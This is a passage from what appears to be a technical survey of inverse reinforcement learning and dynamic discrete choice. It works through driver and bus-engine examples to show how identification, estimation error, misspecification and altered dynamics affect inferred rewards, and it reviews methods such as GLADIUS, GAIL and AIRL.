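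The anchored model estimated the average cost of planting at $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year without one, which would imply that leaving land fallow makes it much more expensive to plant. With resale prices, the estimates were $1,229 and $1,119, which is more consistent with a fallow year restoring the soil. The intervals around these two estimates overlap heavily, so the benefit of a fallow year is uncertain, but a joint test rejected the assumption of zero costs.

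Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. Their predictions differed for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which made it more expensive to replant without a break. The anchored model predicted an increase in cropland, and the model with resale prices predicted a decrease half the size of that increase. Using resale prices to measure $V$ has its own weakness, because it requires assumptions about how the land market works. The comparison shows how much the anchor matters, but neither forecast was checked against an actual tax.

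### A second environment

Another way to separate the three drivers is to observe the same person under different conditions. Suppose that lighter roadworks last year lowered the highway's chance of an on-time arrival to 0.7, and that the driver knew this and took the highway 35.4 per cent of the time. The log-odds for that share are −0.6, so the analyst now has two equations:

$$h+0.4p=-0.2,\qquad h+0.2p=-0.6.$$

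The only solution is $h=-1$ and $p=2$. The indifferent driver would have kept a highway share of 0.450, and the driver who prefers to be late would have taken the highway half the time. With these true values, the analyst can predict the share of 0.269 under the heavier roadworks.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two environments with transition probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ and discount factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. A rival reward has to fit the choices in both, so its difference from the true reward must be a shaping term in each:

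$$c_1(s)-\beta_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)\,c_1(s')=c_2(s)-\beta_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)\,c_2(s').$$

If this can hold for all states and actions only when $c_1$ or $c_2$ is constant, the two sets of choices determine the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues check this condition by stacking the matrices $[I-\beta_1P_{1,a},\ I-\beta_2P_{2,a}]$ for all actions and testing whether the result has rank $2|S|-1$.

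Two bus depots where good engines become worn with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 pass this test. Replacing an engine has the same consequences at both depots, as does keeping a worn one, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ must be equal. Keeping a good engine has different consequences at the two depots, and the equation for that action requires $c$ to take the same value in both states. If the managers face the same costs, an analyst who observed both depots could therefore recover all the costs up to a constant without an anchor.

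Different discount factors can take the place of different dynamics. Two managers at the same depot, one more patient than the other, would also be enough in the two-state problem. But it would be hard to find two people with known discount factors who are also known to have the same payoffs. A deadline can provide similar variation, because the same person has less future to consider as it approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that this variation can determine a reward that stays the same over time if the actions lead to sufficiently varied states and the analyst knows the payoff at the end.

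Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments fully determines the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. Adding a payoff of any size for rain to every action does not change the driver's choices, because she cannot affect whether it rains. This ambiguity does not affect forecasts of her behaviour as long as the weather remains outside her control, but it means the analyst cannot say how much she would lose in a rainier climate.

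The analyst needs less varied records if the reward is restricted to a particular form. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank test for rewards built from a few known features, and this test is easier to pass when there are fewer features. Cao and colleagues study rewards that depend only on the state. One environment can then be enough, because any difference between actions must come from the states they lead to. But if the analyst wrongly assumed that the driver's roads had no payoffs of their own, $h$ would be zero, $p$ would have to be −0.5, and the model would predict that the heavier roadworks raise the highway share to 0.500.

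### Environments that differ too little

Two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless if they differ too little. If last year's roadworks had lowered the highway's reliability only from 0.9 to 0.88, the driver's share would have been 0.440. An analyst who measured it as 0.450 would conclude that $p$ is about zero instead of 2 and would make the same forecast as the clone.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example in which an expert prefers one of two states and acts in two environments. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, a single action has a slight effect. The two environments together pass the rank test however slight that effect is. Yet a reward with the opposite sign, which favours the wrong state,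 explains the expert's choices almost perfectly in both. In an environment where actions have strong effects, planning with that reward performs badly when judged by the expert's own reward.

One proposed measure of how much two environments differ is the angles between the sets of shaping terms they allow. Small angles mean that many rewards almost fit both experts' choices, even without counting those that differ only by a constant, which no observation can rule out. If the environments are different enough by this measure and the learned reward explains both experts well enough, it will perform well under any dynamics. A reward learned from a single expert can also transfer to dynamics close to the original ones. This gives some support to using one environment when the change is modest, but the guarantee weakens as the change grows.

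An analyst who can choose the environments should look for the most informative ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a procedure for doing this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

1. Collect demonstrations in each available environment in turn until the estimated weights are reasonably reliable.
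2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the optimal policy there would respond to small changes in the weights.
3. Collect the next demonstrations where this response is greatest relative to what the earlier data have already settled.
4. Re-estimate the weights and repeat from the second step.

In the driver's case, once the analyst knows the original share precisely, a morning with a reliability of 0.7 provides about 90 times as much information about $p$ as one with a reliability of 0.88.

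Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ over $n$ rounds, a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. Under other dynamics, some error can remain however much more data is collected from the available environments. In their experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods did to learn an equally transferable reward.

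A robotics laboratory can change the friction of a table or the weight of an object and ask for another demonstration, whereas an economist usually has to rely on historical variation. The economist must also assume that people's payoffs stayed the same when their circumstances changed.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Many IRL programs deal with the remaining ambiguity by returning any reward that fits, without indicating how much the alternatives differ. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output whose worst loss over all admissible rewards is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, the analyst should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

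Suppose an analyst wants to forecast the driver's share during the heavier roadworks and assumes that $p$ lies between 0 and 2. The admissible forecasts then range from 0.269 to 0.450. The robust forecast is the midpoint, 0.360, which is wrong by at most about 0.091. The same records have an uninformativeness of zero for forecasting the effect of the toll, because all admissible rewards give the same forecast.

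The robust choice is different when the task is to act on the driver's behalf. A car service might have to pick her road during the roadworks, knowing only that she is one of the three drivers in the table. If it ignores her daily shocks, it can limit its worst expected loss to 0.167 by taking the highway on one trip in six. This protects her in case she likes the highway, but it is a poor forecast of what she would do herself.

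In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli argued in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that worst-case choices can be too conservative and hard to compute. They proposed minimising the average loss over a bounded set of admissible rewards instead. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the best policy on average is the best policy for the average reward. With equal weights on the three drivers, the average highway payoff is −0.333, so the car service would always take the side road. The worst loss would be slightly higher than with the worst-case choice, at 0.2, but a driver who values punctuality would lose nothing.

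It is difficult to decide which set of rewards to average over. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, though seemingly neutral, makes some policies more likely than others before the analyst has seen any data. They construct sets of rewards that avoid this bias and derive formulas for the average reward in each.

Removing that bias does not supply the missing information about $V$. The admissible reward $r_v$ is linear in $v$, so if the analyst treats $v$ and $-v$ as equally likely, the terms in $v$ cancel and the average reward is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Planning with this average, like using the clone, predicts no response to any dynamics change. The prediction can differ from the clone's only if the weights favour some value functions over others, for instance because people usually prefer to arrive on time. With equal weight on all values of $p$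 between 0 and 2, the average reward has $h=-0.6$ and $p=1$, and the forecast for the roadworks is 0.354.

Economists often report the whole range of answers instead. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to calculate the tightest possible bounds on behaviour and average welfare effects, given the data and the analyst's assumptions. If we assume only that the driver does not dislike being on time, her highway share during the heavier roadworks lies between 0 and 0.450, and her loss is at most 0.598. If we also assume that arriving on time is worth no more than three times the original toll, her share lies between 0.198 and 0.450, and her loss is at most 0.378.

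## Estimation theory: unvisited states and wrong assumptions about the agent

The bounds on the driver's response to the roadworks assume that the analyst knows exactly how often the driver takes each road. A real log gives only estimates of these frequencies, and it may contain no record of the states that people reach after a change. The analyst must also assume a discount factor, a set of beliefs and a distribution of shocks, and an error in any of these causes an error in the inferred reward.

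### Two classical estimators

The nested fixed point method comes from Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. The analyst estimates the transition probabilities from the log and chooses a form for the reward with a few unknown numbers $\theta$, such as a running cost per unit of mileage and a price of replacement. The estimate is the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices most likely:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

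To find it, the analyst works through a loop:

1. Guess $\theta$.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess and calculate the choice probabilities $\pi_\theta$.
3. Calculate the likelihood of the recorded choices.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to raise the likelihood, and return to the second step until no adjustment helps.

In the two-state engine problem, the manager replaces worn engines 42.0 per cent of the time and good ones 6.51 per cent of the time. If the rates in the log match these, the search finds the true costs of 1 and 3. But the search has to solve the whole decision problem for every guess, which becomes impossible when there are many states. Ten variables with 20 values each give about $10^{13}$ states.

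Hotz and Miller's two-step method avoids the repeated solving. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities, for instance by counting, and then uses the inversion from the previous section to work backwards to the payoffs. The engine problem is especially easy because replacement costs the same amount, $R$, in both states and always leads to a good engine. The softmax rule gives

$$V(s)=-R+\beta V(\text{good})-\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid s),$$

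and subtracting the equation for one state from the equation for the other leaves

$$V(\text{good})-V(\text{worn})=\log\frac{0.420}{0.0651}=1.86.$$

The log-odds of replacing a good engine are −2.66, and in the model they equal $-R+0.2\beta\times1.86$. With $\beta=0.9$, this gives $R=3.00$. The log-odds of replacing a worn engine are −0.32, and in the model they equal $-R+c+\beta\times1.86$, where $c$ is the running cost. This gives $c=1.00$. The analyst has recovered both costs without solving a dynamic program.

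The weakness of this method is its reliance on rare events. Suppose the log covers 100 months with a good engine, and the manager happened to replace the engine in three of them instead of the expected six or seven. The same arithmetic then gives a replacement cost of 3.95 and a running cost of 1.25. If no action resets the state, the analyst usually also has to simulate future paths, which requires an explicit model of the transitions.

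### GLADIUS and the easier task of cloning

Kang and colleagues designed GLADIUS for problems with too many states for either approach. It fits a neural network for $Q$ by adding a penalty to the cloning loss. Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$, and let $V_Q(s)$ be the log-sum of the fitted $Q$ values. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\hat\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}\{a=a_s\}\left(r(s,a_s)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)V_Q(s')-Q(s,a_s)\right)^2\right].$$

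The first term is the log-loss of a clone. The second is the squared Bellman error, which measures how far the fitted values are from satisfying the Bellman equation, and it applies only to the anchor action.

The true $Q$ minimises both terms, so any function that minimises their sum must also minimise each term. Every solution of this problem therefore also solves the cloning problem. The reverse does not hold, because a clone could assign values of −0.55 and −0.87 to keeping and replacing a worn engine, or 9.45 and 9.13, with the same log-loss. Cloning is the easier task because only the penalty rules out the wrong levels.

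This argument assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the true $Q$. With a small log or a network that is too simple, the two terms can conflict, so the analyst may have to accept a worse fit to the recorded choices to satisfy the Bellman equation.

The penalty is also hard to calculate from a log, because it depends on the average of $V_Q(s')$ over all possible next states, and the log records only one next state for each action. Squaring the error for single transitions adds the variance of $\beta V_Q(s')$. If keeping a good engine is the anchor in the engine problem, the average squared error is 0.45 even at the true solution. Minimising it would push the values of good and worn engines together to reduce the variance. GLADIUS therefore fits a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average of $V_Q(s')$, and subtracts the estimated variance. The program alternates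 between improving $\zeta$ and $Q$, then calculates the reward as $\hat r=\hat Q-\beta\hat\zeta$. It never estimates the transition probabilities.

Kang and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions that sufficiently wide networks can meet, the statistical error in $Q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. This error is an average over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits.

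### The bus-engine experiments

The main experiments simulate a fleet of buses over 100 periods, each bus with a mileage between 1 and 20. Keeping the engine costs an amount equal to the current mileage and adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 to it with equal probability, while replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95. Kang and colleagues trained each method on 80 per cent of the buses and measured the average percentage error of the estimated rewards on the rest.

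| Buses | Nested fixed point | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119.18 | 46.45 |

The nested fixed point method and ML-IRL, a likelihood method from 2023, had an advantage because they received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ simplifies the problem by grouping similar states. IQ-Learn matches the demonstrator's visits without ensuring that the fitted values satisfy the Bellman equation. The large errors for cloning concern only the reward, which cloning is not designed to learn, so a clone with an 80 per cent error in this table might still predict the manager's choices very well.

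The overall error makes GLADIUS's lead over the methods with extra information look more impressive than it is. In the detailed results for 50 buses, GLADIUS has a slightly lower overall error than the nested fixed point method because it gets the replacement cost almost exactly right, which is expected if replacement was the anchor. Its running costs are wrong by about 6 per cent on average, weighted by how often each mileage occurs, against 3.5 per cent for the nested fixed point method. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS is also more accurate on running costs, with an error of about 0.5 per cent against 1.2 per cent.

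To test larger problems, the experimenters added irrelevant variables to the state, each a random whole number between −10 and 10. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2 per cent with two such variables to 6.1 per cent with 20 and 11.4 per cent with 100. SAmQ had an error of 1.8 per cent with two variables and produced no result with 20 or more.

Kang and colleagues also compared the methods at plain imitation in three standard control tasks, expecting cloning to win. With 15 demonstrations of a lunar landing, the clone scored 107.4 per cent of the expert's average and GLADIUS scored 106.1 per cent. With one demonstration, GLADIUS scored 107.3 per cent and the clone 103.4 per cent. Both balanced a pole perfectly, and the clone was slightly better at swinging up a jointed arm. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes, so the results fit the theory that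 cloning is enough for imitation but do not show a consistent advantage.

None of these experiments changed the costs or the dynamics after training. They show that GLADIUS can recover a reward where data are plentiful, which is necessary but not sufficient for predicting behaviour after a change.

### Rewards in states that nobody visited

Kang and colleagues guarantee the estimated reward only on the support of the data, and their bus experiments include mileages near the edge of that support. In the 1,000-bus experiment, about 92 per cent of the records are at mileages 1 to 5, and none shows a manager keeping an engine at mileage 9 or 10. The true cost of running an engine at mileage 10 is 10. GLADIUS estimates it as 13.7 with 50 buses and 9.4 with 1,000, while the nested fixed point method gives 9.7 and 10.1.

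These errors hardly affect the scores in the table, which weight each mileage by how often it occurs. They would matter if replacement became much more expensive, because managers would then keep their engines longer and the buses would reach the mileages with the least data. An inferred reward therefore does not avoid extrapolation for a change of this kind. The nested fixed point method also extrapolates, and does it well only because the modeller specified that costs rise linearly with mileage.

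An error in the reward for one state can also affect predictions for other states. Suppose the depot in the two-state problem has always employed mechanics who stop worn engines from getting worse. It now dismisses them, and a worn engine that the manager keeps will break down by the next month with probability 0.5. A broken engine stays broken until the manager replaces it. The old log contains no broken engines, so the costs of running and replacing one are guesses. The table shows how these guesses affect the predicted treatment of worn engines, even though the manager often visited the worn state.

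| Cost of running a broken engine | Cost of replacing a broken engine | Predicted replacement rate for worn engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 54% |
| 6 | 8 | 93% |

An analyst who continues the pattern from good to worn engines would choose the second row. If that row is right, the forecast of 50 per cent is exact and the clone's 42 per cent is too low. But if breakdowns also damage the rest of the bus, as in the last row, the forecast is little better than the clone's. A bad guess about the costs of broken engines affects the value of every action that might lead to a breakdown, whereas a clone's bad guess about broken engines would not change its predictions for worn ones.

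Several kinds of structure can justify a guess. A parametric form, such as a cost proportional to mileage, can be extended to new mileages if engineers have reason to believe that it holds there. If the reward depends only on fuel, labour and delay, the analyst can estimate a new state's reward by measuring these features, provided that all three varied enough in the old log to estimate their weights. A reward that depends only on the state helps with untried actions in familiar states, because their value depends only on where they lead, but it does not reveal the reward of an unfamiliar state. Records from other agents can fill some of the gaps if those agents share the same rewards.

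An analyst can also learn from the states an agent avoids. A log may contain no breakdowns because managers replace engines early to prevent them. If the analyst knows the risk of a breakdown from factory tests, the analyst can infer how bad managers expect a breakdown to be from how much they spend to reduce that risk. The analyst still cannot tell how much of the harm comes from the breakdown itself and how much from what follows, so the forecast can still fail if the change affects what follows.

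Extrapolating a reward is safer than extrapolating a policy when the reward has the simpler form. In the bus simulation, the running cost rises by exactly 1 per unit of mileage. The log-odds of replacement rise by 1.30 between mileages 1 and 2 but by only 1.00 between 8 and 9, and this curve would change with the price of an engine or the rate of wear. A straight line therefore fits the reward exactly at any engine price, but fits the policy only roughly at the old price. For single decisions such as the driver's trips, the advantage disappears if only differences in reward matter, because the log-odds are then the difference between the two rewards, and extrapolating one is the same as extrapolating the other.

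### A wrong discount factor

The estimators above treat the discount factor as known, although choices made under one set of conditions generally do not reveal it. Suppose the true factor is $\beta$ but the analyst assumes $\beta'$. Keeping the true $V$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+(\beta-\beta')\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

This wrong reward, combined with the wrong discount factor, reproduces the observed choices exactly. The error can be large because long-run values can be about $1/(1-\beta)$ times as large as one-period payoffs. With $\beta=0.99$ this factor is 100, so a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor can produce an error as large as the payoffs themselves.

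The next table shows the results of applying the two-step method to the engine records under four discount factors. The true factor is 0.9, but all four pairs of costs reproduce the original replacement rates.

| Assumed discount factor | Estimated running cost | Estimated replacement cost | Forecast after a subsidy of 1 | Forecast if good engines wear out with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
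| 0 | 2.34 | 2.66 | 66% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.85 | 61% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 55% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 3.03 | 53% | 25% |

An analyst who assumes that the manager ignores the future makes the same forecast as the clone for faster wear. For the subsidy, the analyst's forecast is the clone's with 1 added to the log-odds. The previous section showed that choices determine the effect of a known payment whatever reward the analyst picks, but this is true only if the analyst uses the correct discount factor.

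A mistake about the planning horizon has similar effects. A manager who faces the true costs but looks only one month ahead would replace a worn engine 24 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed an infinite horizon would estimate the running cost at 0.62 instead of 1 and forecast a replacement rate of 37 per cent after the subsidy, when the actual rate would be 43 per cent.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied such mistakes in general in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their results concern the worst case over possible rewards. The effect is smaller in the engine table, where assuming 0.99 instead of 0.9 changes the forecasts by only two or three percentage points.

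### False beliefs and other ways of choosing

Suppose the driver values punctuality at 2 but believes the highway gets her there on time with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.9. She takes the highway 35.4 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows the toll is 1 and assumes her beliefs are accurate will conclude that she values punctuality at 1.

If the operator then puts up a sign with the true figure and she believes it, her highway share will rise to 45.0 per cent. The analyst predicts no change, because the analyst's model assumes she already knew the figure. If an upgrade to the side road raises its chance of an on-time arrival from 0.5 to 0.7 and she knows this, her highway share without the sign will fall to 26.9 per cent, but the analyst predicts 31.0 per cent. A clone misses both responses, so the inferred reward still predicts the effect of the upgrade better than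 a clone does.

The softmax rule can fail even when beliefs are accurate. In the earlier example where only 60 per cent of drivers consider the highway, raising the toll to 2 would lower the highway share to 31.5 per cent. The softmax rule, which assumes that every driver considers both roads, predicts 23.1 per cent. The operator's revenue per morning would be 0.63 rather than the predicted 0.46.

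More data of the same kind will not expose these mistakes if the model is flexible enough to fit any choice probabilities. A restricted reward can fail to fit, which gives some warning, but the analyst cannot tell from the poor fit alone whether the reward or the model of the agent is wrong. Data from varied conditions help more, because an analyst who had seen the driver respond to several tolls could compare her responses with those the softmax rule implies.

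### Sensitivity to the shock distribution

Timothy Christensen and Benjamin Connault, in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, measure how much a forecast depends on the assumed distribution of shocks. Let $F_*$ be the usual assumption, such as the Gumbel distribution, and let $\kappa$ be the forecast. They look for the smallest and largest values of

$$\kappa(\theta,F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(\theta,F)=\hat p,\qquad D(F\,\|\,F_*)\le\delta.$$

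The first condition requires the model to reproduce the observed choice probabilities $\hat p$. The second keeps the distribution $F$ within a distance $\delta$ of the usual assumption, measured by, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The payoffs $\theta$ can change along with $F$, since the analyst would have estimated different payoffs under a different distribution. The search covers infinitely many distributions, but Christensen and Connault show that for given payoffs it reduces to a convex optimisation problem with a small, fixed number of variables.

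One of their examples is the simulated firm from the previous section. Under Gumbel shocks, a subsidy of 0.9 raises its entry rate from 93.6 to 95.0 per cent when demand is high, and from 87.5 to 90.3 per cent when demand is medium. Once they allow other distributions, the lower limit in both cases is no change in the entry rate. For high demand, the forecast reaches that limit at a $\delta$ of about 0.025, which is as far from the Gumbel distribution as moving every shock by about a quarter of the subsidy. At a $\delta$ of about 0.15, the upper limit for high demand reaches 100 per cent.

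The subsidy is a known payment, so every reward that fits the firm's choices gives the same forecast if the shocks are Gumbel. Without the Gumbel assumption, the choices no longer determine how much entry responds to the subsidy. The model still rules out a fall in entry, and for medium demand it also limits entry to a level below 100 per cent.

In a second example, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and the government introduces a tax. If the shocks are normally distributed, the chance that exactly one firm enters falls from 75.0 to 14.3 per cent. If they can follow any distribution that fits the same data and has a mean of zero, the chance after the tax could be anywhere from 0 to 37.9 per cent. Under all of these distributions, the tax cuts the chance of a monopoly by about half or more, but the forecast of 14.3 per cent depends on the normal assumption.

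Such checks are harder in dynamic models. *Distributional Robustness* points out that the distribution the analyst is adjusting also determines the averages the model must match, which makes the numerical integration difficult.

### Confidence intervals for counterfactual values

Flexible methods such as neural networks usually smooth their estimates to reduce noise, and this smoothing biases any quantity calculated from the estimates. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to remove most of the bias and calculate valid confidence intervals.

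This approach starts from the log-policy reward, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which differs from the true reward by potential shaping. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so the difference in value between two policies is the same under both rewards, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. An analyst can therefore compare policies without choosing an anchor action.

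To estimate the value of a policy $\pi$, the simple approach is to fit a clone $\hat\pi$, use $\log\hat\pi$ as the reward and average the resulting value over the starting states. The debiased estimator adds the average of the following correction over all recorded transitions:

$$\hat w(s)\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}\left(\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\hat V(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\right)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}-1\right].$$

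The weight $\hat w(s)$ compares how often $\pi$ would visit a state, after discounting, with how often the state appears in the log. The expression in round brackets detects errors in the estimated long-run values, since it averages zero when they satisfy the Bellman equation. The final ratio minus 1 detects errors in the clone, since it averages zero when the clone is correct. After the correction, the remaining bias depends on products and squares of estimation errors. If two components are each wrong by 10 per cent, the product of their errors is only about 1 per cent.

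In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent who re-optimises after losing some options. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97.0 per cent of runs for the fixed policy and 94.3 per cent for the re-optimising agent. With 2,500 trajectories, those figures fell to 93.7 and 90.0 per cent, so the intervals can be somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

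van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to two older economic studies. One used records of 731 illnesses among American employees in 1987, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.95, the model predicts that a ban on visits during the first three days would reduce discounted visits by 0.225 per illness, with an interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The other used records of 2,104 couples and their choice of contraception. Removing sterilisation as an option would change discounted births by −0.004 per couple, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011, mainly because couples would switch to temporary contraception. Neither forecast comes with a check against people who actually faced the restriction.

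The predicted fall in doctor's visits is almost the same for discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, but the estimated rewards differ. If the payoff for working without seeing a doctor is set to zero, the estimated payoff for staying at home without seeing one at the start of an illness is 0.18, 0.46 or 0.86, depending on the discount factor. The same records can therefore give very different estimates of how much employees dislike working while ill.

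The estimated value to employees rises by 0.379 when they lose access to a doctor, with an interval from 0.285 to 0.473 that reflects only sampling error in the chosen measure. The increase does not show that the ban would benefit them, because the measure leaves out the shocks. If the shocks are real reasons to see a doctor, such as unusually bad symptoms, employees who choose optimally cannot gain from losing the option.

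The same applies when the dynamics change. The method can produce an interval for the value of an agent who follows the log-policy reward in a new environment. But if the options and the amount of noise stay the same, that agent behaves exactly like the clone. More logged data would narrow the interval, but it would not make the prediction that behaviour will stay the same any more accurate.

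## Simulation experiments with altered dynamics

In a simulation, an experimenter can let a method learn in one environment, change the environment, and compare the method's behaviour with the correct response. The bus-engine experiments with GLADIUS did not change the environment. Since 2017, several groups have run experiments that do, using simulated robots, viewers of a recommendation service and hospital patients. Inferred rewards often did better than copied policies in these tests, but they failed when the method placed too few restrictions on the reward or had too few records of the agent.

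### Matching the expert's visits

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, known as GAIL, that learns from demonstrations by practising in the environment:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell these records from the expert's.
3. Use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards states and actions that the discriminator takes for the expert's.
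4. Repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

At that point the learner visits each state and takes each action as often as the expert did. Practice also exposes the learner to the states its own mistakes lead to, which protects it from learner-induced shift. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never closed more than 60 per cent of the gap between random behaviour and the expert's score. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simpler task, reaching for a target with an arm.

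GAIL's training signal helps little after the dynamics change. A discriminator that can no longer separate the learner's records from the expert's gives every record a probability of 0.5, so it contains no reward to plan with. An analyst could instead retrain GAIL in the new environment with the old demonstrations, but how often the expert visited each state depended on the old dynamics as well as on her preferences.

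In the old records of the two-state engine problem, about 31 per cent of engines are worn at any time. Suppose good engines now become worn with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. The learner can keep the share of worn engines down only by replacing them more often. If it minimises GAIL's measure of mismatch, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, over long-run frequencies, it replaces worn engines 61 per cent of the time. The manager's true rate falls from 42 to 28 per cent, so the retrained learner's rate moves in the wrong direction and ends up further from the manager's than a clone's would.

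### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward remains when training ends. Their method, AIRL, calculates the probability that a record came from the expert as

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\hat\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a function that the program trains. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere. But this now requires $f=\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, so $f$ still contains information about the expert.

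If $f$ can be any function of the state and action, the program has only recovered the log-policy reward, which gives the same forecast as a clone under any new dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict it to the form

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward, and $h$ absorbs the potential shaping. They prove that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers that reward and $h$ recovers the long-run value $V$, each up to a constant. The proof also requires that every pair of states be linked by a chain in which neighbouring states share a predecessor. To act in a new environment, a program plans with $g$ and discards $h$.

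In one experiment by Fu and colleagues, a point moves through a small maze towards a goal, and during training it has to go around a wall on the left. An unrestricted reward can fit this behaviour by rewarding the left turn itself. In AIRL's restricted form, the left passage is valuable because it leads to the goal, so its value belongs in $h$, and $g$ is high only near the goal. When Fu and colleagues moved the opening to the right, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With unrestricted rewards, the agent kept trying the now-blocked path. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −29.9, and GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that compares whole trajectories, scored about −41.

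In a harder test, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. With GAIL's policy, which had been nearly optimal for the intact ant, the disabled ant did not move forwards and scored −58.8. GAN-GCL also failed, scoring about −44, but it had performed poorly even on the original tasks, so its failure here is weak evidence about transfer.

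A learner trained on the true reward scored 315.5 with the disabled ant. One trained on AIRL's reward scored only 41 per cent of that, so AIRL's reward indicated the direction of travel but was a poor substitute for the true reward. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also lowered scores in unchanged environments. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

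Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL on randomly generated decision problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward depended only on the state, and the state-only version of AIRL recovered it. After they changed the transition probabilities, planning with this reward gave optimal behaviour, while planning with the reward learned without the state-only restriction did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

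These problems suited the state-only restriction, but many economic problems do not. In the engine problem, replacement has a cost of its own. If the reward depended only on whether the engine was good or worn, the log-odds of replacing a good engine would be a fifth of those for a worn one, because a good engine that is kept becomes worn only 20 per cent of the time. The recorded log-odds are −2.66 for a good engine and −0.32 for a worn one, a ratio of about eight, so no state-only reward can fit these records.

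The description of the state also affects how well a reward transfers. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) considers simulated ants with different pairs of disabled legs. Typical leg positions differ between ants, so a reward based on them is hard to transfer. The torso moves in mostly the same way, so the proposed method learns a reward from the torso alone. An analyst who chooses the state description by hand must already know which parts of the state matter to the agent.

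Fu and colleagues' transfer tests used GAIL's policy rather than an ordinary clone. Wu and Choudhury (2024) tested a clone in an altered environment in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*. Their expert always took the leftmost branch of a seven-level decision tree. The learner had "shaky hands", meaning that a random action replaced its chosen one 20 per cent of the time. It could return to the previous branching point after a mistake, but no demonstration showed this. The clone could not find its way back, while a reward-based learner did and earned more reward.

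An expert with shaky hands would presumably still go left along the demonstrated path, so the clone failed because the demonstrations didn't include states off that path, as in learner-induced shift. The reward-based learner's success shows that a reward can guide learning after a change, but this learner had also practised with shaky hands before the comparison, so it had more to learn from than the demonstrations.

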